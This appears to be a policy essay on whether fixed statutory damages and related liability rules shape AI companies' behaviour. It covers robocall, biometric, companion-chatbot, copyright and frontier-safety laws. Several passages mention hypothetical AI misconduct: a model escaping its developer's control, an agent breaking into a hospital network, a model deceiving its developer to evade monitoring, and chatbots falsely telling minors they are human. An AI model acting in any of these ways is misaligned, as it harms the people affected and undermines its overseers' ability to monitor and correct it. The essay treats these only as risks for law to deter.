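Few judges are likely to hold that AI-generated voices fall outside the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice." Since "prerecorded" already covers recordings, "artificial" should mean something else, most obviously speech that a machine synthesizes. A defendant could reply that Congress had in mind machines that cannot listen, and that an AI agent is closer to a human employee because it can answer questions and take a request to stop. That is a reasonable argument for a new exemption,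 but a weak one about the meaning of "artificial." *McLaughlin* does more to weaken FCC interpretations that depart further from the Act's wording, such as its treatment of text messages as calls.

### Suing OpenAI for a customer's messages

Plaintiffs can sue the business that used the AI. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas against a Michigan law firm and two affiliates, which allegedly used AI-generated telemarketing to find clients. In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, filed in late 2025, William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, also seeks to hold the technology's suppliers liable for marketing texts from a company called Fresh Start Group. He alleges that OpenAI's software generated the texts and that they were sent from phone numbers belonging to Twilio, which sells texting services to businesses.

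His proposed class includes everyone in the United States who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, without having consented, at a number on the do-not-call list. National Law Review's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts* (2025), an article from a law firm that defends companies, puts the theoretical exposure at more than a trillion dollars. This figure is rhetorical, since it starts from the writer's impression that businesses use OpenAI's models for hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day. He supposes that 1% are illegal and calls this tens of millions a day, although 1% of hundreds of millions is only millions. To reach the total, there would then have to be a billion dollars of violations every day for almost three years, within a four-year period that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The writer himself thinks a court would never accept such a broad class.

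The suit still raises the serious question of whether a company that supplies the words or the phone numbers for a call has "made" it. In 2015 the FCC advised courts to ask who took the steps needed to place the call, and whether anyone else was involved enough to count as the caller too. For a company that runs a calling platform, one factor was whether it knowingly let customers use the platform illegally. National Law Review likewise suggests that Lowry might have a case if he can show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the violations. But the 2015 test is another FCC interpretation that trial courts no longer have to follow, so suppliers are now less certain whether they could be liable.

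Courts also disagree on whether a do-not-call claim like Lowry's can rest on texts. In April 2026 a federal judge in Arizona let a man bring a claim based on 350 texts, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026). He sued a convenience store chain and its marketing company, so that case also involves a supplier. Orrick's *Court allows putative class action to proceed* (2026) reports that a judge in Illinois allowed a similar claim against a car dealership that spring. The federal appeals court for that state has since ruled that such claims cannot rest on texts. Kelley Drye notes that a California judge has allowed an appeal on the question.

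If the aim is to prevent unwanted texts at the lowest cost, the customer is usually the best defendant, because it chose the recipients and should know whether they consented. Twilio can see how many messages go to each number, but OpenAI may see only the wording. The main argument for suing suppliers is that the customer may be judgment-proof, in which case nobody with money has a reason to prevent the violations.

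But liability for suppliers could easily cause over-deterrence. Suppose 1,000 businesses each use a developer's model to write 10,000 marketing texts, and 1% of the texts are unlawful. Each business faces $50,000 in damages, but the developer faces $50 million. At a cent per text, the developer's revenue is $100,000. Even an effective price of $1 per violation would use up that revenue, so the developer would probably ban all marketing texts, including the 99% that are lawful. If the developer were liable only after learning that a particular customer was breaking the law, it would have a reason to cut off that customer and keep the others. It would also have a reason not to find out, unless the rule covered what it should have known.

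A California privacy case treats suppliers differently. ConverseNow provides an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone. A customer sued it under the state's wiretapping law, which allows $5,000 per violation. ConverseNow would not count as an outsider listening in if the assistant was merely the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let the claims proceed, adopting what Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) calls the "capability" approach, under which a supplier counts as an outsider if it is capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its products. AI suppliers can therefore reduce their risk by giving up the right to use their customers' data, which would also give callers some real protection.

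### Face photos uploaded to chatbots

In October 2026 an Illinois man, Cesar Padilla, brought a proposed class action over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, according to KQED). Padilla had uploaded selfies and asked Grok to turn them into other pictures, including a professional headshot. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that he alleges Grok "captured biometrics" from the selfies without his written consent. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* adds that he accuses the company of storing the data. The radio station Cities 92.9 describes a similar suit against Google by a man who had asked its Gemini chatbot to edit his photo.

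BIPA does not cover ordinary photographs, so Padilla has to show that Grok scanned the geometry of his face. A program could alter a portrait without taking measurements that identify the person in it. In 2024 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a BIPA suit against Musk's social network X over PhotoDNA, which platforms use to find child abuse images. The software converts each image into a string of numbers and compares it with those of known illegal images. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* explains that the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that PhotoDNA scanned face geometry. If the suit had succeeded, damages meant to protect people would have given X a reason to drop this safety measure for pictures uploaded in Illinois.

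If Grok does scan faces, SpaceXAI will struggle to use the defense that worked for Samsung. Samsung had supplied a tool without receiving the data, but people using Grok send their pictures to SpaceXAI.

The 2024 amendment would limit the damages. A user who uploaded fifty selfies could probably recover damages for collection only once, the same as a user who uploaded one. If SpaceXAI had 300,000 users in Illinois (an invented figure), it would owe $300 million for negligent violations. A consent screen would cost far less, but it would cover only the person who clicked on it. If that person uploaded a picture of five friends at a wedding, the friends would not have signed releases and could together claim $5,000. SpaceXAI could respond by refusing to edit group pictures in Illinois, much as Google leaves face detection out of its doorbells there.

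Other plaintiffs, who use Facebook and Instagram, accuse Meta of taking their facial data to train AI models, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta argues that they cannot show it used their particular photos, and that BIPA's exception for financial companies protects it because it has a financial services subsidiary. The first argument could work for many developers, since users rarely know what is in a training set, but developers that document their training data carefully would lose that defense.

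A developer might also be liable for data that another company collected. Oberoi, in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face*, reports on two suits filed in October 2026, which allege that delivery robots scan passersby and customers collecting their food. One complaint says that the robot company Coco shares its data with OpenAI for training. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so has never shared any. The suits are against the robot companies, but BIPA's consent rule also covers businesses that buy or otherwise obtain biometric data. If Coco did share its data with OpenAI, and the data included face scans, OpenAI could owe damages to people who had only walked past a robot. That risk gives developers a reason to ask their suppliers for proof of consent.

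### Three state laws on companion chatbots

The laws that come closest to setting fixed damages for AI safety violations cover companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Washington's House Bill 2225 take effect in January 2027. Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 in March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

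The laws may also cover general-purpose chatbots. California's definition includes any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, a think tank's comparison, notes that coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker intended. Oregon's definition is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, raising emotional topics unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

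The table gives each law's main provisions. The California column describes the law as passed in 2025, before an amendment that removes its duties to minors.

| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would think it human | At the start and at least every three hours |
| Reminders for minors | Every three hours, if the operator knows the user's age | Every three hours, if it knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Every hour, if it knows the user's age or aims the chatbot at children |
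| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol | Published protocol, with further help for users who remain at risk | Published protocol, which also covers eating disorders |
| Injury needed to sue | Injury in fact | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Injury to business or property |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same | Actual damages, which a judge may increase |
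| Annual report | To the state, from July 2027 | On a public website | Disputed |

Washington has some of the strictest duties of the three states but the weakest incentive for private suits. It does not offer fixed damages. The Future of Privacy Forum says it does in its key takeaways, but its own enforcement section and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contradict this. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so consumers can sue for their actual losses, an injunction and legal fees (Mayer Brown, 2026). A judge can triple the damages, subject to a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. Since the Act requires an injury to business or property, a teenager who suffered only distress would have difficulty suing.

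None of these laws lets people sue without an injury beyond the violation itself, as BIPA does under *Rosenbach*. A user in Oregon who already knew that the chatbot was a machine has probably lost nothing through a missing notice. Someone who paid for a subscription believing that a person was writing back has lost money, and someone who became depressed on learning the truth may have suffered another kind of injury. The injury requirement removes many trivial claims, but it also makes class actions harder because a judge may have to ask what happened to each user.

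Such suits are a poor way to enforce duties that protect the public as a whole. Oregon requires operators to report every year how often they referred users to a crisis service, but if an operator publishes nothing, it is hard to identify a user who is injured by the omission. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the act gives the attorney general no enforcement power, so perhaps nobody can enforce the reporting duty. The law firm says that Washington also requires operators to publish such information online, whereas Future of Privacy Forum lists only California and Oregon as requiring annual reports.

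All these duties fall on the "operator." California defines this as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state, which would normally be the company behind the app, not the developer of the underlying model. Oregon's definition also includes a person who "controls" the chatbot, and a plaintiff could argue that this covers a developer that hosts the model and can change how it behaves. But the app company decides the chatbot's persona and whether users see a notice, so it can usually prevent violations more cheaply than the developer can.

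### Counting violations in a conversation

The Oregon act awards $1,000 "for each violation" without defining "violation". *Oregon SB 1546*, by the law firm Baker Botts, warns that a court could count every session, or even every message, as a separate violation.

Suppose a companion chatbot that users could mistake for a person lacks the required notice, and 10,000 people each have one 40-message conversation with it. In the last column, each person has 30 such conversations.

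| What counts as a violation | One conversation each | Thirty conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | 400,000 × $1,000 = $400 million | $12 billion |
| Each conversation | 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million | $300 million |
| Each user | 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million | $10 million |

Counting only the chatbot's messages would halve the figure in the first row. Liability would still depend on how much people chatted, which has little to do with how badly the missing notice misled them.

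The wording of the act best supports one violation per user. An operator must provide the notice "on the artificial intelligence companion platform," so an operator whose platform has no notice has broken that rule once. Each individual injured by the violation can sue and recover $1,000. A plaintiff could argue, by analogy to *Cothron*, that the operator fails to give notice again whenever someone opens the app. This is possible, but BIPA's rule concerned an act that White Castle repeated at every scan, whereas Oregon's concerns a notice missing from a website or app. The text does not support counting each message as a violation, since the operator need not repeat the notice with each one.

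Even after a court has settled on the unit of violation, the $10 million is also a maximum, because every user must show an injury. If 5% could do so, the operator would owe $500,000.

Violations of other duties in the same act are counted differently. If an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A child who chatted for nine hours without any reminders could perhaps claim $3,000 for the three that were missed. Counting each missed reminder seems sensible, since each one prolongs the session the rule is meant to interrupt.

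The duties that most resemble AI safety require an operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from telling minors that it is human, simulating romantic interest in them, or making them feel guilty for leaving. An operator violates the law by failing to take such measures, and a bad answer is only evidence of that failure. An operator with good safeguards therefore owes nothing even if its chatbot tells 50 children that it is a real person, while an operator with poor safeguards might owe $1,000 to each injured child, however many times the chatbot said it. This is close to a negligence rule, so it gives operators a reason to invest in safeguards up to the standard that courts set, but courts have not yet set one.

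### California's new rules for children

California has stopped using fixed damages for its chatbot duties to minors. Senate Bill 1119, signed in September 2026, deletes those duties from the 2025 law and replaces them with a much longer set. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot or substantially changing it. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behavior, including excessive flattery and encouraging children to hide their use of the chatbot. Larger operators must pay for independent audits.

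Children can sue for breaches of many of these duties, but for actual damages rather than a fixed sum. They can also seek legal fees, a court order against the operator and any other relief the judge thinks proper. *California Opens the Courthouse Door* (Gonzalez, 2026) explains that a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress," which the law does not define. Gonzalez thinks the prospect of legal fees may still attract lawyers. The $1,000 per violation still applies only to what remains of the 2025 law, mainly the general notice, the self-harm protocol, the annual report and a warning that chatbots may not suit some minors.

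The larger fixed sums now go to the government. A public prosecutor can seek a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If the 10,000 users in the earlier example were all children, a single negligent failure could cost the operator up to $50 million, and nobody would have to prove that a child was hurt. But prosecutors may have less time and money for such cases than private lawyers would.

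In June, the bill counted violations more strictly, treating each failure to tell a child that the chatbot was AI as a separate violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The final text has no such clause. The committee also discussed a New York proposal under which, if a chatbot encouraged a child to do something harmful and the child did it, courts would presume that the chatbot had caused the injury. The committee objected that this might appear to favor one side. Without the presumption, a family must prove what led a troubled child to self-harm, which is the kind of dispute that fixed damages avoid.

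The new law does deal with one weakness of liability, the incentive to keep poor records. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, or if it has warned a parent of an imminent threat, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Private damages depend on the harm, so a longer record does not automatically multiply them, though it can help the family win.

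The old duties to minors should lapse on January 1, 2027, when new California statutes normally take effect, but most of the new duties do not begin until July 1. For the six months in between, neither law will require operators to remind a child to take a break.

### Anthropic's payment for pirated books

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action by authors. This is the largest known payment by an AI company under a law with statutory damages. Copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 per book.

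Anthropic settled over pirated copies of books, not over training its models on books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use, which the law permits without the author's consent. He ruled the same about scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million copies from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and kept them as a permanent library. The judge held that this was not fair use and left the damages for a trial. In July he certified a class, and by the end of August the two sides had agreed to settle.

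Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, except any it had to keep for legal reasons. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past conduct, but they can still sue over future downloads or any of Claude's output.

Anthropic paid per work, and the class excluded duplicates and works without a timely copyright registration, so only 482,000 works qualified from the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Averaged over all seven million, the payment was about $214 per copy. If buying and scanning a book costs $30, piracy cost about seven times as much as obeying the law.

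Anthropic paid more than four times the statutory minimum per work, whereas Facebook paid less than a tenth of BIPA's minimum per person in its case. Class size alone therefore doesn't explain why other large class actions settled for so little. The plaintiffs had unusually strong evidence, a ruling in their favor on the pirated library, and a trial only months away. A jury could have awarded from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic could also afford the settlement, which was less than 1% of its $183 billion valuation in an investment announced days before the terms became public.

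Anthropic changed its conduct before authors sued it in August 2024. Alsup's ruling says that the company became less keen on training on pirated books for legal reasons, and that earlier that year it began buying print books in bulk, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. The change is some of the best available evidence that a leading AI developer will pay for a lawful alternative when it sees a legal risk, although the ruling does not separate the effect of statutory damages from that of copyright law in general. The response was incomplete because Anthropic kept the pirated files. It may have seen little to gain from deleting them, since that would not have undone the original infringement.

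It is less clear whether damages on this scale would have prevented the downloads. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, when it was a new company trying to catch up with larger rivals. A startup in that position might accept a large bill several years later in exchange for immediate access to millions of books, since it would have to pay only if it was still in business, and could do so easily if it had succeeded.

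## Could fixed damages make frontier developers invest more in safety?

Anthropic paid identifiable authors for wrongs that a court could count by book. Other AI products can also cause small harms to many identifiable people, and experience under the TCPA and BIPA is a fair guide to how developers would respond to fixed damages for those harms.

Fixed damages are a poorer guide to how much developers should invest in preventing rare disasters. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escape its developer's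 control.

Victims normally sue after an injury, which in these cases may be too late. By then the developer may be bankrupt, and nobody may be able to prove which model helped the attackers. A legislature could instead set damages for each breach of a safety procedure, such as releasing a model without a required test, and the developer would pay even if the breach harmed no one. BIPA works like this for fingerprints, since an employer owes $1,000 for collecting them without a written release, whether or not anyone steals the data.

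This is the best argument for extending fixed damages to frontier safety. It holds only if lawmakers can define the procedure, someone can detect a breach and sue over it, the number of breaches rises with the danger, and following the procedure makes a disaster less likely.

### Turning safety into a rule that a developer can break

Paperwork requirements are easier to write into law than a duty to test a model well. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If a law required only "a test for help with biological weapons", a developer could comply by asking the model ten easy questions. If the law listed the questions, the developer could train the model to refuse only those.

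Even the scope of such a law can become outdated quickly. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counts operations as the law does, Anthropic could release some of the world's most capable models without owing the safety report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model. The TCPA's definition of an autodialer similarly became outdated, but over decades. California's legislature expected some of this and told a state department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027.

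Courts can also work out a standard case by case. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to a 1932 case in which an American court held that a tugboat without a working radio breached its duty of care, although most tugs had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk without one. They argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force because a court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. This approach is flexible, but a developer learns exactly what its duty was only after the harm, so it suits compensation better than it suits fixed damages.

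Anyone can see that a company has not published a required document, but only a few engineers may know that it skipped an internal test. Damages for each provable breach give the company a reason not to record the skipped test, just as they give it a reason not to log a chatbot's failures. SB 53 tries to deal with this by protecting employees who assess safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the state, and it must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections are probably more useful than a private right of action would be, because a customer who receives an unwanted text can keep it as evidence for a lawyer, while nobody outside the company has similar evidence of a skipped test.

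It is also unclear who could sue. In *TransUnion*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that if a woman drives home near a reckless driver and arrives unharmed, her escape is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". A skipped test that has not yet led to a disaster is similar, so private plaintiffs would probably have no standing in federal court. A state could let them sue in its own courts, as Illinois did, but it would have to decide who qualifies. Alexander Rosenbach had a claim because the park took his thumbprint. Nobody has a comparable connection to a skipped bioweapons test, which endangers people equally whether or not they have used the model.

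Finally, a developer can follow a procedure without becoming safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts despite formal compliance. Fixed damages could make this worse, since a company can avoid them by completing a required step without acting on the result. This is a serious objection to penalizing only paperwork failures. It is a weaker objection to penalizing failures to run tests, because a bad result is at least hard for the company's own staff to ignore.

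### One skipped test

Suppose a law requires developers to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer with 100 million users skips the test, which would have cost $4 million, including the delay. Skipping it raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The developer should have run the test, because the expected harm from skipping it is $10 million, more than the test would have cost.

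If the law set damages at $1,000 per release, the developer would owe $1,000 and save almost the whole $4 million, but at $1,000 per user it would owe $100 billion. That would ruin most developers. It is more than the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in what the Associated Press called a record share offering (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). A court might well reduce the sum, or the parties might settle, but even at the $94 per person that Facebook paid in Illinois, the developer would owe $9.4 billion, or 940 times the expected harm.

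The table adds two models. One is much weaker than the original model, so skipping the test raises the chance of the disaster by only one in ten million, and the test is not worth its cost. The other is as dangerous as the original, but only the developer's 2,000 employees use it. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, so this case is realistic.

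| Rule | Dangerous model, 100 million users | Weak model, 100 million users | Dangerous model, 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per release | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 per user | $100 billion | $100 billion | $2 million |
| Penalty equal to the expected harm | $10 million | $1,000 | $10 million |

Counting releases or users gives the same result for the dangerous public model as for the weak one. Counting users also makes skipping the test on the dangerous internal model $2 million cheaper than running it. A per-user count measures audience size, which matters for unwanted calls but has little to do with how much damage a single attacker could do.

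A penalty equal to the expected harm leads to the right decision in all three cases if the state catches every breach. If it catches one in four, the penalty has to be four times as large, or $40 million for the dangerous models. But somebody has to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance. If one expert says one in 100 and another says one in 100,000, the expected harm is either $100 million or $100,000, and there is no history of such disasters to check either estimate against. The developer knows the most about its model and has a strong reason to produce a low estimate.

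A legislature could avoid that argument in court by setting a few sums in advance, perhaps $40 million for models near a dangerous threshold and $10,000 for the rest. It would have to classify models by something known before the test, such as the test results of the developer's previous model. This would be crude, but much less crude than counting users.

### Damages for disasters that have not happened

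The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to make developers pay for rare disasters. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argues that ordinary liability has two gaps. First, victims usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and a court won't accept "not building the system" as one. Second, most of the expected harm may come from events so large that nobody could collect damages, because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer function.

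For the first gap, Weil would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for harm from systems they cannot predict or control. For the second, he would add punitive damages to smaller cases that resemble the disaster. If *a* is the chance of a small incident, *b* the chance of the disaster and *U* the harm from the disaster that the developer could never pay for, a simple version of the extra sum is

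*M* = (*b* / *a*) × *U*.

The developer then expects to pay *a* × *M* = *b* × *U*, the part of the risk it would otherwise ignore. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $1 million of damage. If such break-ins are 1,000 times as likely as a disaster that would leave $100 billion in damages unpaid, the developer should owe $100 million on top of the $1 million.

One reader objected that this might discourage only the small incidents. A developer could cheaply block its agent from hospital networks and leave the underlying fault in place. It would face fewer lawsuits and the public would get fewer warnings, but the disaster would be as likely as before. Weil accepts this danger and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one.

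That answer removes much of the reward for suppressing warnings, but it can leave the developer with no new reason to repair the underlying fault. If the hospital block is the cheapest precaution and does nothing about that fault, the developer owes no extra damages for the break-in. A court would also need to know how each possible precaution would affect a disaster that has never occurred. Weil himself says the approach works poorly where small incidents are rare, or where executives expect them to be.

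Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The extra sum in the hospital example is 100 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected an award that was 145 times the compensation. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than a change by the courts. A legislature could perhaps set the extra sum by statute as a fixed amount for certain kinds of incident, since courts apply a looser constitutional test to statutory damages. A fixed amount would lose much of the precision that makes Weil's idea attractive.

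A law could use both Weil's proposal and damages for skipped procedures such as tests, since they have different weaknesses. Weil's proposal can fit the payment to the danger, but it needs a warning incident. Damages for skipped procedures can apply without one, though the amount is mostly guesswork.

### Whether a developer could pay

Both approaches assume that the developer has the money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the paper.

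He found it extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought it likely for most of the startups. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and its main assets were its software and its staff, who could leave. Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, but they might instead have pulled out. OpenAI, worth $300 billion, was in a similar position on a larger scale.

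These figures are badly out of date. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, about 29 times Trout's figure. The table compares three liabilities with the two valuations. The largest is the cost of a pandemic that kills a million people, valuing each life at $10 million.

| Liability | Share of Anthropic's value in early 2025 | Share in November 2026 |
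|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 33% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 167% | 6% |
| $10 trillion | 167 times | 5.7 times |

A company's market value would fall sharply after a disaster it had caused, but Anthropic could probably now survive a $20 billion liability by selling shares. This makes large penalties a more credible threat than they were in 2025. No developer could pay for the pandemic, and smaller developers may still be unable to pay even $20 billion.

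Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that an inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, even in 2025. He thought the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident. He gave more weight to competition for customers. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts gains business, so competition encourages that kind of safety. But customers rarely notice a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and competitors can copy the research that achieved it.

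If Trout is right, an expected penalty still has some effect, but to change a developer's decision it has to exceed the value of releasing a model sooner. A developer that would earn $20 million a day from a new model gains $280 million by releasing it two weeks early. A one-in-four chance of paying a $40 million penalty, which is an expected penalty of $10 million, would not deter it. A safety test that delayed release by two weeks would therefore cost this developer far more than the $4 million test in the earlier example.

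Trout prefers compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies mostly exclude. He would have a few major developers buy it from one specialized insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. This has an advantage over fixed damages, because the insurer could inspect developers' precautions, pay for safety research and charge careless developers more before anybody broke a rule. However, insurance also reduces the developer's own losses, and Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. An insurer with no past disasters to study would have the same trouble as a court in estimating the one-in-1,000 chance, although it would lose money if it guessed too low.

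Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick payment, but the cap does not limit the damage an accident causes. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in exchange for certified safety practices. This would make sense if certification improved safety more than the cap harmed it by weakening developers' incentive to reduce risk further, but nobody has shown this for AI.

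### California and New York

The two main state laws on frontier safety already use penalties per violation, but the money goes to the state. New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can owe a penalty | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
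| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; summarize the risks of internal use for the state; make no misleading safety claims | The same, and also file ownership and contact details and help pay for the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it happened, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
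| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, a modest version of a risk-based penalty. New York's law also states that it creates no private right of action, and the same wording appears in the state's legal code (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Neither law takes away people's existing rights to sue over an injury.

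Legislators reduced the penalties before settling on these texts. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists New York's original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. It also lists a current penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the ownership details.

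The current penalties alone cannot justify much spending. A developer that skipped the $4 million test, having promised in its framework to run it, would owe at most $1 million in each state for a first violation. It would save $2 million even if both states imposed the maximum. Neither law defines a violation precisely, so an attorney general might try to count every skipped test or every day of delay as a separate violation. The laws probably have more effect through publicity and through later lawsuits, in which victims could cite a company's published promises as evidence of what it should have done.

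New York also changed what it punishes. Its original law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, barred developers from releasing a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The replacement requires a developer to comply with its own framework. This is much easier to enforce, because a court can compare the company's conduct with its words, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to 20 tests can break 20 promises, so it has an incentive to commit only to "appropriate testing", which it can hardly fail to do. Developers must publish and justify any important change, which discourages them from weakening a framework later but not from starting with a vague one.

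Both laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers might never report an agent that broke into a hospital's network and hurt nobody, so the states would miss many of the warnings that Weil's proposal depends on.

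Congress may replace both laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

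*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text. If a developer would earn $20 million a day from a new model, a three-month block would cost it about $1.8 billion in revenue, far more than any penalty in California or New York. The power to block a release might therefore encourage more testing than damages would, provided officials could recognize an unsafe model.

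### Private suits and liability shields

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argue against private enforcement. They say that lawyers who keep a share of the damages look for minor, widespread violations rather than serious ones. Their examples include suits under the TCPA and a woman who sued more than 600 hotels over the accessibility of their websites without intending to stay at them. When an AI system causes harm, they say, an investigator has to work out whether the developer, the business using the model or the user was at fault, and may do more good by letting a company correct the problem than by fining it. They would leave enforcement to prosecutors and reserve private suits for people who have been injured.

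Goldberg and Hansen's argument is persuasive about damages per user for a skipped test. Such a suit would threaten the developer with enormous damages even though no client had been injured, and the developer might settle even if its testing had been adequate. The argument is less persuasive as a defense of relying on attorneys general, since Texas waited more than a decade to sue under its biometric law. They also assume that somebody will be injured in time to sue, which is true of discrimination or a privacy breach but may not be of a catastrophe.

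Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, would reduce private liability further. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Expert certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature, and developers would no longer have to guess what a jury might think reasonable.

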